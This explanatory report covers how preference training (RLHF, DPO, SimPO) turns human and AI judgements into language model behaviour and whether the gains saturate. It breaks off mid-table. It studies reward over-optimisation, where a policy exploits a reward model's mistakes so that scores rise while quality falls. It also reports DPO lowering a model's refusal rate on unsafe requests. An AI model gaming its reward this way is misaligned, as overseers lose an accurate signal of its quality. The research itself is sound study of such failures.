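# How preference training transfers human judgements into language model behaviour, and whether the transfer saturates

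## What is preference training, and how can its effect be measured?

Preference training adjusts a language model using judgements, made by people or another AI model, about which of two answers to a prompt is better. Training makes the model more likely to write answers like the preferred answer and less likely to write answers like the other. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI said it used to train ChatGPT. Developers use comparisons because nobody can write a formula for a clear explanation or a kind tone, but most people can tell which of two explanations is clearer.

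The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025, revised through September 2026) traces the modern form of preference training to a 2017 experiment in which people compared pairs of short clips of Atari play and a program learned to play from their choices. Researchers applied the method to language models in 2019, then to summarising, and by 2022 to general assistants.

### The order of training

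A language model is first pretrained to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text. This produces a base model, which continues text instead of answering it. Lambert gives the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was" to Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta. The output names George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, fragments of legislation and a remark about the 2009 calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama 3.1, responds with two sentences that name Bush as president and give the dates of his two terms. The difference comes from post-training, which is all training after pretraining.

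Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates example answers. Developers then collect preference pairs, each made up of a prompt and two answers, one marked as better ("chosen") and one as worse ("rejected"). The next stage is preference training, in which the model is trained on those pairs. Engineers call the model the policy during this stage because they treat it as a probability distribution over possible answers. They also keep a frozen copy from just before the stage began, called the reference model. OpenAI's InstructGPT set this pattern in 2022 with fairly little data: roughly 10,000 example answers for SFT, comparisons on 33,000 prompts, and 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning.

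A preference pair gives the model information about whole answers, including what to avoid, whereas SFT teaches it to reproduce one particular text, token by token. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai et al., 2021) tested when learning from comparisons helps, using models from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. When quality was a matter of degree, as in people's comparisons of summaries, models trained on comparisons distinguished better answers from worse ones more accurately than models trained by imitation, and the advantage tended to grow with model size. When the label was pass or fail, such as whether code passes its tests, there was little difference.

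By 2026 preference training is one stage among several. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' guide, places it between SFT and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the result, such as whether a maths answer matches or tests pass. Tülu 3 followed that order with about a million SFT examples, a million preference pairs and ten thousand checkable prompts. DeepSeek used checkable reasoning problems for most of the reinforcement learning of its R1 model and added learned preferences at the end. Some newer recipes train specialist models, nine for Kimi K3 and more than ten for Nemotron 3 Ultra, and then distil them into one. A finished model's behaviour therefore rarely shows the effect of preference training alone.

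Some preference labels also now come from AI models instead of people. Lambert estimates that a single human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a label from a strong AI model costs less than a cent. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model compares two answers against written principles, and its judgements replace human ones. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) notes that this shifts the work of checking from supervising annotators to auditing the text of the principles. Training can be even further removed from human judgement. The open recipe *Rufus-Air* (2026) has a stage called RLHF in which an existing open scoring model supplies every reward, and the team collected no new human labels.

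Developers still use human preference data. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports engaging paid workers for "preference selection", among other tasks, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data among that model's post-training material. No leading developer has disclosed how much weight it gives human choices relative to AI-generated ones. As a rule of thumb, Lambert says that human labels are noisy but not very biased, while AI labels are consistent but systematically biased. If that is right, the two kinds of data will have different errors, and a result obtained with one may not hold for the other.

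### From comparisons to scores

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a typical way of collecting human preferences. Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with Anthropic's models and saw two possible replies at each turn. Those working on helpfulness picked the more helpful and honest reply. Those trying to provoke bad behaviour picked the more harmful one, which training then treated as the rejected reply. Crowdworkers could show how strongly they preferred a reply on an eight-point scale, but training used only which reply they preferred. The "chosen" label records only which reply was better, and both may be wrong, as Lambert observes in the chapter on preference data in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

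The usual next step is to train a reward model: a language model with its output layer replaced, so that it reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward. To connect numbers with choices, engineers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two answers. If they are equal, the formula gives a 50% chance that judges will prefer A. If A's reward is higher by 1, the chance is 73%, rising to 88% for a gap of 2 and about 95% for a gap of 3. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices in the dataset as probable as possible, by minimising −log P(chosen preferred to rejected) over all the pairs. A pair that the model ranks correctly by a gap of 1 contributes a loss of 0.31. A pair that it ranks wrongly by the same gap contributes 1.31,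 so confident mistakes have the largest effect on training.

The formula uses only the gap between the two rewards, so rewards of 7 and 6 give the same prediction as −2 and −3, and a reward of 7 means nothing on its own. The gap describes how predictable the choice is, not how much better the winner is or whether the judges agree on why. If 73 out of 100 labellers prefer A, the best-fitting gap is about 1, whether all 100 found it a close call and wavered, or 73 firmly preferred A and 27 just as firmly preferred B.

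### Reward minus a penalty

With a reward model in hand, the obvious plan is to train the policy to score as high as possible. Engineers do this with a restraint:

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Training maximises the average reward of the policy's answers minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. In the formula, x is a prompt, y is an answer the policy writes to it, π is the policy and π_ref is the reference model. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero when the two are identical, and it grows quickly when the policy often writes things that the reference model would almost never write. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty.

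Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, with rewards 1 and 0, and the reference model writes each half the time, for an average reward of 0.5. A policy that writes the better answer 90% of the time has an average reward of 0.9 and a KL divergence of 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. At β = 0.5, the penalty is 0.18 and the objective rises from 0.5 to 0.72. At β = 2, the penalty is 0.74 and the objective falls to 0.16, so training would produce a smaller change.

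The restraint exists because the reward model only estimates quality, and it is less reliable for answers unlike those it was trained on. If the policy is optimised too far against the reward model's score, true quality stops rising or starts to fall, which researchers call over-optimisation. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the reinforcement learning algorithm used in most early work, pursues the restrained objective by having the policy write answers, scoring them and adjusting the policy. DPO (direct preference optimisation) aims at the same objective but trains directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. How either method changes the probability of particular answers depends on the pairs and on β. KL divergence measures how far a policy has moved but not in which direction, so two runs with equal KL may have learned quite different things.

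### Where a judgement can get lost

In this report, transfer means a change in the model's behaviour, caused by preference training, towards the kind of response labelled as better. Four steps lead from a person's opinion to that change, and any one of them can fail even if the others work.

The first runs from opinion to label. In the lecture Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, devotes to preferences, the complaint is that RLHF borrows from economics a theorem allowing one number to stand for a person's preferences, while meeting almost none of the theorem's conditions. People's preferences drift during labelling, depend on how the question is put, and can run in circles. It matters, too, which people are asked: *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, lists a narrow population of labellers among the limitations of early RLHF. (Flaws in the labels themselves are a large subject of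 their own.)

Information is lost between the label and the reward score mostly because the score combines honesty, tone, length, format and the labeller's taste into a single number. If labellers tended to choose answers that were both more accurate and longer, the reward model can't reliably separate the effect of accuracy on their choices from the effect of length.

Preference training may be too weak to change the policy much, even with a good reward model, or so strong that the policy exploits the reward model's mistakes. Bai and colleagues tested for the second problem by splitting their crowdworkers' comparisons in half and training a reward model on each half. They then trained policies against one reward model and scored them with both. The two scores stayed close up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used for training gave higher scores than the other,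 so part of the apparent gain was an artefact of its half of the data. The test can't detect mistakes that the two reward models share, and they may share some because they learned from the same pool of workers.

The last step is from training prompts to new ones. Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained mainly on helpfulness did much worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and vice versa. A full answer is usually the better reply to an ordinary request but the worse reply to a request for help with a bank robbery, so a preference learned from one kind of prompt tends to be wrong for the other. Training on a mixture of both largely fixed the problem. It came from which prompts the data covered, so more comparisons of the same kind would not have revealed it.

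Outsiders can seldom trace a human judgement all the way to its effect on a model's behaviour. Developers publish documents describing how their models should behave but rarely release the preference labels, and Lambert calls the connection from data to behaviour largely unaudited.

### What researchers measure

Reward-model accuracy is the easiest measure to compute. Researchers set aside some preference pairs and count how often the reward model gives the chosen answer the higher score; random guessing would score 50%. They do this before training the policy, which is why Lambert calls the measure "a proxy for a proxy". Two reward models that are both 80% accurate can affect the policy differently. If one makes its mistakes at random, the policy learns a somewhat noisy version of what labellers wanted, but if the other makes all its mistakes by favouring the longer answer, the policy learns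 to be long-winded.

Win rate is the share of comparisons in which people or an AI judge prefer the policy's answer to one from another model or a person. Crowdworkers preferred answers from Bai and colleagues' best model to those of professional writers about 57% of the time, though the researchers warn against reading this as a measure of performance on real-world tasks. Some studies convert win rates to Elo points, the scale used to rate chess players, on which 57% is a lead of roughly 50 points. A win rate depends on the opponent and the judge. The Rufus-Air team, for example, used a reward model as the judge every five training steps, on prompts kept out of training. A rising score in these checks shows that the policy has learned to answer new prompts in ways that a reward model scores more highly, but not whether people would agree.

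A third approach is to measure a specific trait before and after preference training, such as how often the model refuses, how long its answers are, or how many common misconceptions it repeats. This can reveal effects that win rates do not show. Bai and colleagues found that training on their crowdworkers' choices raised large models' scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular falsehoods. It also made the models' language about every racial and religious group they tested more positive, though differences between groups remained. A before-and-after difference does not establish transfer by itself, since any extra training may shift a trait. A convincing test compares the model with one given the same prompts and the same amount of training, but with the labels shuffled or reversed.

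For values and political views, researchers can also ask the model survey questions and compare its answers with those of a group of people. Suppose 60% of the group agrees with a statement. If the model agrees 90% of the time before training and 70% after, the gap has shrunk from 30 percentage points to 10. A model that always agrees would match the majority answer but still be 40 points from the group's rate of agreement, so the result depends on whether a study scores the majority answer or the whole distribution. It also depends on which group the study picked, since moving towards one group may mean moving away from another.

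These measures cannot be converted into one another, and there is no standard unit of transfer. Even within one measure, the same difference in quality can produce different reward gaps in different datasets. Suppose two answers have a true reward gap of 2, so that careful labellers choose the better one 88% of the time. If every labeller instead answers at random on one pair in five, they choose it about 80% of the time, and a reward model fitted to their labels will give the same answers a gap of 1.4. Equal changes in win rate can also require different changes in reward. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, going from a 50% to a 60% win rate takes an increase of 0.4 in the reward gap, while going from 85% to 95% takes 1.2.

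Studies also differ in the number of preference pairs, the number of passes over them, the value of β and the starting model. If training on 10,000 pairs raises a win rate by 15 points in one study and shifts agreement with a political statement by 8 points in another, we can't conclude which kind of judgement transfers faster. A ranking is defensible only within a study that holds these factors and the measure fixed and varies only the judgements.

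### Three things "saturation" can mean

Saturation means that gains level off as data or optimisation grows. The word covers three patterns that call for different responses. The invented scores below show how a model's win rate against its own starting point changes as the number of preference pairs doubles.

| Preference pairs | Diminishing returns | Plateau | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% |
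| 10,000 | 58% | 58% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| 40,000 | 64% | 62% | 60% |
| 80,000 | 65% | 62% | 55% |

With diminishing returns, each doubling of the data still improves the model, but by less than the last, and whether to continue depends on cost. On a plateau, more data brings no improvement. In a reversal, extra training makes the model worse, so a developer who keeps going passes the best model. The three columns are identical up to 20,000 pairs, so researchers who stop there cannot tell which curve they are on.

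Telling them apart is harder than the table makes it look. If each win rate rests on 500 comparisons, chance alone moves it by about two points either way, so the step from 64% to 65% could be a plateau. The choice of axis can also mislead. Bai and colleagues found that reward rose roughly linearly with the square root of the KL divergence during much of training. That relationship is a straight line when reward is plotted against the square root, but it shows diminishing returns when plotted against KL itself, since doubling the gain in reward takes four times the divergence.

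A curve may also flatten because of the measure rather than the model. A test on which the model already scores 98% can show little further improvement, and a judge who cannot tell two good answers apart will call it a tie however much one of them has improved. One measure can also rise while another falls. In over-optimisation, the reward model's score keeps rising after people have begun to like the answers less. Adding preference pairs can correct a reward model's mistakes, whereas optimising further against a fixed reward model gives the policy more chance to exploit them, so a plateau as pairs are added is not evidence of a plateau as optimisation increases, or the reverse.

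## How does a choice between two answers change what a model writes?

The objective of reward minus a KL penalty has an exact solution, which describes the policy that perfect training would produce:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Each answer's new probability is its old probability times exp(reward/β), divided by Z(x). Z(x) is the sum of those products over every possible answer to the prompt, so the new probabilities add up to 1. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, took this formula from earlier work and built DPO on it.

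The proof that π* is optimal starts from the KL divergence, which is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the policy's own answers. For one prompt, the objective is therefore the average of r − β log(π/π_ref). Taking logarithms of the formula for π* and rearranging gives r = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z. Substituting this for r turns the objective into β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the second is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise, so any other policy does worse.

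### The starting model matters

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, the better one's reward is higher by 1, and the penalty strength β is 0.5. Perfect training multiplies the odds of the better answer by exp(1/0.5), or about 7.4. If the model started out writing it half the time, the odds go from 1:1 to 7.4:1 and the probability rises to 88%. If it started at 5%, the odds go from 1:19 to about 7.4:19, and the probability reaches only 28%. The effect of the same judgement and penalty therefore depends on how often the model wrote the better answer before training.

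The table gives the better answer's probability after perfect training, for the same reward gap of 1 and three values of β.

| Probability before training | β = 2 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 8% | 28% | 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 96% |

An answer that the reference model would never write stays at zero whatever its reward.

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) expresses the same result in terms of judges. If a share α of judges prefer the better answer, perfect training multiplies that answer's odds by (α/(1 − α)) raised to the power 1/β. A reward gap of 1 corresponds to 73% of judges preferring the better answer. A policy that started at 50% would end at 73%, matching the judges, only if β were 1. With a smaller β, it would favour the better answer more strongly than the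 judges do.

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) gives 0.03 to 0.1 as a common range for β in DPO. In theory, values this small would make a model write the preferred answer almost every time. In practice, trained models write it far less often, partly because of how DPO learns from each pair.

### From the formula to DPO

Nobody can compute Z(x), since it requires adding up every possible answer. Rafailov and colleagues avoided it by solving the formula for the reward:

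r(x, y) = β log[ π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] + β log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so they have the same Z(x), and it cancels. What remains is a prediction of the judge's choice that uses only probabilities from the policy and the reference model. Write y⁺ for the chosen answer, y⁻ for the rejected one, and m for the difference in implied reward:

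m = β log[ π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x) ] − β log[ π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x) ]

The DPO loss for the pair is −log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + exp(−m)). This is the usual reward-model loss with the policy's own probabilities in place of a separate model's scores. Its gradient, which determines how each training step changes the model's parameters, is:

∇loss = −β × σ(−m) × [ ∇log π(y⁺|x) − ∇log π(y⁻|x) ]

The part in square brackets pushes the chosen answer up and the rejected answer down, and the factor σ(−m) sets the strength of the push. At the start of training the policy and the reference model are identical, so m is 0 and every pair has a weight of 0.5. As the policy learns a pair, the weight falls to 0.27 when m reaches 1 and to 0.05 when m reaches 3. If training on other pairs pushes m down to −1, the weight rises to 0.73. Training therefore concentrates on pairs where the implied ranking is wrong,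 and the other pairs gradually lose influence. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate. Later researchers have questioned the emphasis on mistakes, and *FocalPO* (2025) changes the loss to concentrate on pairs that the model already ranks correctly.

This ranking is relative to the reference model. A positive m means that the policy has moved towards the chosen answer since training began, though it may still give the rejected answer a higher probability.

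### Fresh answers and target margins

PPO subtracts the penalty, β log(π/π_ref), from the reward of each answer the policy writes, so it gives feedback on what the policy currently produces. An answer with a probability of 0.1% appears about once in 1,000 samples, so PPO has few chances to reinforce a good but rare answer. DPO can train on a rare answer if it is in the dataset, but a fixed dataset gives no feedback on other answers the policy starts to write. Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO did at least as well as PPO at sentiment control, summarisation and single-turn dialogue, using models of up to 6 billion parameters.

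Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, dropped the reference model altogether. SimPO, short for simple preference optimisation, scores an answer by its average log-probability per token and adds a target margin, γ:

loss = −log σ( β × average log π(y⁺|x) − β × average log π(y⁻|x) − γ )

With β = 2 and γ = 1, both within or near the ranges that Meng and colleagues recommend, the weight on a pair falls to one half when a typical token of the chosen answer is about 1.65 times as probable as a typical token of the rejected one. In DPO the weight is one half when the relative probability of the two answers is the same as in the reference model, even if that model strongly favoured the rejected answer. SimPO therefore uses the same target for every pair. Increasing the margin improved the model's writing at first and then made it worse. Without averaging over tokens, training produced longer and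 poorer answers.

Meng and colleagues reported that SimPO beat DPO by up to 6.4 points on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark and up to 7.5 on Arena-Hard. GPT-4 Turbo judged the answers on both benchmarks, and the preference labels also came from AI models. But people voted on one of the models, a version of Google's Gemma 2 9B, in the public ranking Chatbot Arena, where it rose from 36th to 25th place after SimPO training.

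Later comparisons make SimPO's advantage over DPO look smaller. In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with each method. SimPO scored 25.9% and DPO 25.1% on AlpacaEval 2 after a correction for length. On Arena-Hard they scored 30.0% and 28.9%, with overlapping margins of error. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) cites a test by Li (2026) of 20 DPO variants, none of which beat the original after Li corrected for the number of comparisons.

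Training settings can matter more than the choice of variant. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with many combinations of β and learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. For the 4-billion-parameter model, an AI judge's ratings put the best and worst combinations about 295 Elo points apart, so the best would beat the worst in roughly 84% of comparisons. DPO's whole improvement over the SFT model was 176 points, and the worst settings left the model rated below the SFT model.

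### Why both answers can become less likely

Since only the difference between the two answers enters the loss, whatever they share gives no signal. If both are polite, the pair teaches nothing about politeness. Pan and colleagues derive a general version of this. When chosen and rejected answers are independent draws from two distributions, the policy with the lowest DPO loss is proportional to:

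π_ref(y|x) × [ π_chosen(y|x) / π_rejected(y|x) ]^(1/β)

At β = 0.5, an answer that appears twice as often among chosen answers as among rejected ones gets four times its old weight, while an answer that appears equally often in both gets no boost, even if it is good.

The loss can also fall while the chosen answer becomes less likely. Say both answers start with a log-probability of −100 and β is 0.1. Training lowers the chosen answer to −110 and the rejected one to −130. The difference m is now 2, and the loss has dropped from 0.69 to 0.13. But the model is about 22,000 times less likely than before to write the chosen answer word for word.

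Several groups had already observed that preference training can lower the probability of the preferred answer. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) named this effect likelihood displacement and investigated where the lost probability goes. In the paper's simplest experiment, DPO trained a model on one prompt, which asked it to respond to a statement with a single token. Training OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never" cut the probability of "No" from 85% to 1% at its lowest point, averaged over ten runs. Much of that probability went to "Yes".

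The paper traces this shift towards opposite meanings to how a model picks its next token, which is by comparing an internal vector for the text so far with a stored vector for each token. DPO pushes the internal vector along the difference between the chosen and rejected tokens' vectors. When the two tokens are similar, like "No" and "Never", the subtraction removes what their vectors share, and the remaining direction can point towards a token with the opposite meaning.

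For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the model's internal vectors for the two texts. They used this score to rank the pairs in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset with labels from GPT-4, and trained models on groups of 512 pairs at five levels of similarity. The more similar the two answers in a pair were, the further the probability of the chosen answer fell, and for the least similar pairs it rose. The number of characters that differed between the two texts did not predict the effect, so two answers can look different and still cause it.

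The effect can defeat the purpose of the training. Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two replies to each of a set of unsafe requests. A judge model identified which replies were refusals. Refusals were preferred to compliance, and a reward model chose between two replies of the same kind. For more than 70% of the requests, both replies were refusals. After DPO, the model's refusal rate across the whole set fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, even though the refusal was the preferred answer in every pair that contained only one. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the least similar answers raised the refusal rate. Adding an SFT term, which rewards imitating the chosen answer, to the loss also prevented the drop, but improved the refusal rate less than filtering the pairs did.

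Some falls in a chosen answer's probability are harmless. Whenever a policy moves away from the reference model, the reference model's typical answers lose log-probability on average, so chosen answers that resemble them tend to lose some too. According to *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), DPO raises an answer's probability if it wins comparisons more often than the policy currently implies, and lowers it if it wins less often. A good answer that the policy overrates will therefore lose probability. The lost probability may also go to paraphrases that people would like just as much. Razin and colleagues suggest this is common in general instruction-following, where DPO has a good record.

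A drop in the chosen answer's probability is a bigger problem when few answers are acceptable. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites studies in which DPO weakened maths and reasoning, where probability taken from a correct answer is likely to end up on a wrong one. *DPO-Shift* (2025) shows the probabilities of both the chosen and rejected answers dropping on test prompts as well as in training. The drop also tends to persist. In the experiments in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), 99.63% of the chosen answers that lost probability during the first pass through the data kept losing it in each of the next three. A modified loss, which strengthens the pull towards the reference model for any chosen answer that starts to lose probability, cut this to 4.21%.

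### Why trained models still misrank pairs

Preference-trained models often give the rejected answer a higher probability than the chosen one, even though DPO's loss falls as the policy separates the two. In 2024, Chen and colleagues found that well-known models ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly on most of the common preference datasets they tried. On one of these, AlpacaFarm, Zephyr-7B-DPO ranked 42% of pairs correctly, where perfect training would have given about 99%. Length explains part of this, because chosen answers are often longer, and a longer text has a lower total probability because it is the product of more factors. But the model still ranked only 54% of pairs correctly when the comparison used average probability per token.

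Chen and colleagues followed three models through DPO training on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, in which crowdworkers made the choices. In the run they describe most fully, which used the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially misranked pairs by the time the loss on held-out data was lowest. It mostly widened the gap between the two answers in pairs the model already ranked correctly.

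Direct preference optimisation (DPO) can almost stop updating the model on a pair of answers long before the model ranks the chosen answer above the rejected one. Suppose β, which scales the log-probability differences in the DPO loss, is 0.1, and the reference model gives the rejected answer a log-probability 5 higher than the chosen one. To reverse the ranking, training has to reduce the loss on that pair from 0.69 to 0.47. If the difference is 50, which can easily arise between answers of a few hundred words, the loss has to fall below 0.007. By then the pair's weight in the gradient has shrunk from 0.5 to about 0.007.

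In 2026, Yang and colleagues showed that even perfect training can leave a pair misranked. The answer that rose from 5% to 28% is an example. With a reward gap of 1 and β at 0.5, any better answer that starts below about 12% will end below 50%. They conclude that DPO and RLHF optimise different things in such cases, because DPO's loss falls with any improvement on the reference model. That conclusion is debatable, because Chen and colleagues derive that the two methods have the same optimum if the data reflect how often judges choose each answer and the policy can fit those frequencies exactly. In that ideal case, the misranking comes from the KL penalty in both methods. To reduce misranking, Yang and colleagues add a margin to DPO's loss, which is larger for pairs of answers to which the reference model gives low probability. After training on pairs labelled by a reward model, their method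 scored 32.6% on Arena-Hard, against 28.9% for DPO.

When a policy can't fit all the judgements at once, what it learns also depends on how often each pair of answers is compared. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) demonstrates this with three answers that have rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single adjustable number, so raising the first answer's probability always lowers the second's. With ten comparisons for each pair, DPO gives the second answer, which is the best, a probability of 48%. If the judgements stay the same but 50 of 60 comparisons are between the first and third answers, DPO raises the first answer's probability and the second's drops to 21%. The average reward is then 0.895, compared with 1 for choosing at random. Large language models are far more flexible, but they also have to fit many judgements with shared parameters.

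Preference training can improve a model's writing even if the model still misranks pairs of answers. The model will almost never reproduce either of two long answers word for word, and its style can improve without a change in how it ranks them. Chen and colleagues themselves advise against treating ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. They found that early in training, ranking accuracy rose together with the win rate that GPT-4 assigned to the model's own answers. Once the model had moved further from its starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. How far such reversals extend is part of the question of over-optimisation. Across Mahadik and colleagues' Qwen3 runs, the loss on held-out pairs had a rank correlation of only 0.10 to 0.18 with benchmark results, so choosing the model with the lowest loss may mean choosing a poor one.

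### Better answers or wider gaps?

If DPO learns from differences, pairs with the largest difference in quality might be the best training data. Pan and colleagues tested this by varying the quality of the chosen answers and the size of the gap separately. They started from the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B and used answers from UltraFeedback, which a reward model, rather than people, scored for quality. They measured performance by the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo.

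With the gap held roughly constant, better chosen answers raised the win rate by 8.7 points when the gap was large (from 24.3% to 33.0%) and by 7.1 points when it was small (from 21.3% to 28.4%). Widening the gap raised it by 4.6 points with high-quality chosen answers and 3.0 points with low-quality ones. These smaller gains still overstate the effect of the gap, because the chosen answers in the wide-gap datasets also had somewhat higher scores. When Pan and colleagues kept the chosen answers identical and swapped only the rejected ones, a wider gap added only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

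Another of their experiments had similar results. They paired the best available answer to each UltraFeedback prompt with rejected answers from four levels of quality, and the win rate stayed between 33.6% and 36.5%. When they always used the worst answer as the rejected one, improving the chosen answer from low quality to the best available raised the win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. The SFT model's win rate was 12.7%, so training on even the weakest of these datasets doubled it.

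This seems to conflict with the theory, which gives the chosen and rejected answers equal and opposite roles. Pan and colleagues argue that the ratio in their formula matters most for answers that are common among the chosen, and making a bad rejected answer worse need not change the ratio for those answers. They also prove that if the rejected answers come from the current policy and β is small, DPO is almost the same as SFT on the chosen answers with a KL penalty. In practice, the two had similar results on UltraFeedback, with 37.6% for this form of DPO and 35.8% for SFT. Much of what DPO transfers may therefore be imitation of good examples.

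That is compatible with likelihood displacement because the data differed. Pan and colleagues chose answers clearly better than the rejected ones, whereas most pairs in the refusal experiment consisted of two refusals. The practical lesson for developers is to find excellent chosen answers and avoid pairing near-duplicates, and to worry less about finding terrible answers to reject. It is less clear how far this lesson applies to human judgements, because an AI system both scored the data and judged the results.

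### What changes inside the model

A few studies have looked for the effects of preference training in a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) studied Qwen3-8B. "Value" here is a reinforcement learning term for the expected success of the current course of action, and doesn't refer to moral values. They took 300 synthetic conversations in which a player guesses a hidden rule from feedback of +1 or −1, and compared the model's activations just before and just after the text satisfied the rule. The average difference is a direction in activation space, which they call the value axis. When they pushed activations along this axis while the model worked on maths problems, the model backtracked less and more often said that its answer would be correct.

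Jiang and colleagues then used DPO to train 50 copies of the model, each to pick one arbitrary word, such as "grapefruit", from a list of four or five. Before training, the preferred word had the highest reading on the value axis in 21% of trials, close to chance. After training, that share rose, but only to 36.2%. They trained ten more copies to avoid a word, and the share of trials in which that word had the lowest reading rose from 21.9% to 27.3%. The DPO loss does not include this axis, so these changes were a side effect of learning the choice.

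The effect extended from the lists to ordinary sentences, where readings rose about 25 times as much for the preferred word as for words preferred only in other copies. The preference also changed how the models carried out an unrelated task, writing code. When Jiang and colleagues asked them to use the preferred word in a program's variable names, the models wrote shorter code with fewer comments, as they did when pushed along the axis directly. An avoided word had the opposite effect. The evidence comes from one model of modest size, and the axis may partly reflect quirks of the guessing game used to find it.

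With word preferences, the experimenters know exactly what the labels favour, but ordinary preference data mix many traits. In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these traits with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into thousands of features that often have a recognisable meaning, such as list formatting or flattery. They froze the model and trained a small add-on that could strengthen or weaken these features at one layer. For training, they used SimPO's loss and UltraFeedback pairs with quality scores from a reward model.

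In Gemma 2 2B, the share of active features related to style and formatting rose by about 155% after training, while the share related to concepts such as honesty, ethics and safety fell by 44%. In the 9B version, the first share rose by 256% and the second fell by 54%. Ferrao and colleagues switched off the add-on's adjustments one group at a time. In the smaller model, removing the style adjustments raised the loss from 2.58 to 5.12, whereas removing the honesty, ethics and safety adjustments raised it only to 2.63. In the larger model, the loss rose from 2.46 to 3.21 without the style adjustments and to 2.67 without the honesty, ethics and safety adjustments. Most of what the add-on had learned about predicting the preferred answer was therefore about presentation.

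The reward model's own bias towards formatting could have produced this result, so it does not establish that people reward style over honesty. The add-on also does not fully reproduce the effects of ordinary training. On GSM8K, a test of school maths, the 9B model's score fell from 76% to zero with the add-on, but the same model scored 78% with full SimPO training. Ordinary preference training must therefore have changed the 9B model rather differently from the add-on.

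## What do the judgements in preference data contain?

Ferrao and colleagues' add-on learned mostly about style and formatting, but it learned from answers scored by a reward model rather than by people. To find out what people reward, researchers can examine the labels before training a model on them. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) does this for seven widely used datasets.

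A model learns nothing from a preference pair about what the two answers share, so the choice of answers limits what information the labels can contain. This especially matters for values, because the two answers in a standard pair often express similar values.

In two of the datasets, people received the same instruction, to start a conversation about something that reflected their values. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) collected answers from 21 models. The answers differ mainly in tone and in whether the model engages with the topic at all. For Community Alignment, researchers told a single model to write four answers with diverse values. Those answers are similar in style but differ in content, such as whether they mention the environment or social justice. The two datasets can therefore teach a model quite different things, regardless of the raters'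 views.

### What raters favour

To find how the two answers in each pair differ, Movva and colleagues used an embedding model to convert each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then subtracted one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder broke these differences into 32 features, about four of which are active in a typical pair. GPT-5 read five pairs in which a feature was strong and wrote a short description of it, such as "uses emojis". A smaller version of GPT-5 applied the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers dropped any feature whose description didn't fit. They then used a regression to estimate how each feature changes an answer's chance of being preferred when the difference in length is held constant.

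The researchers express each effect as a change in win rate. On LMArena, the public voting site formerly called Chatbot Arena, the effect of refusing a request is −31 percentage points. When two answers are the same length and only one refuses, the refusal wins about 35% of the time and the other answer about 65%. The table gives some of the effects for five datasets, from which the researchers removed questions with a correct answer, such as maths problems.

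| Dataset | Who judged | Raised the win rate | Lowered the win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
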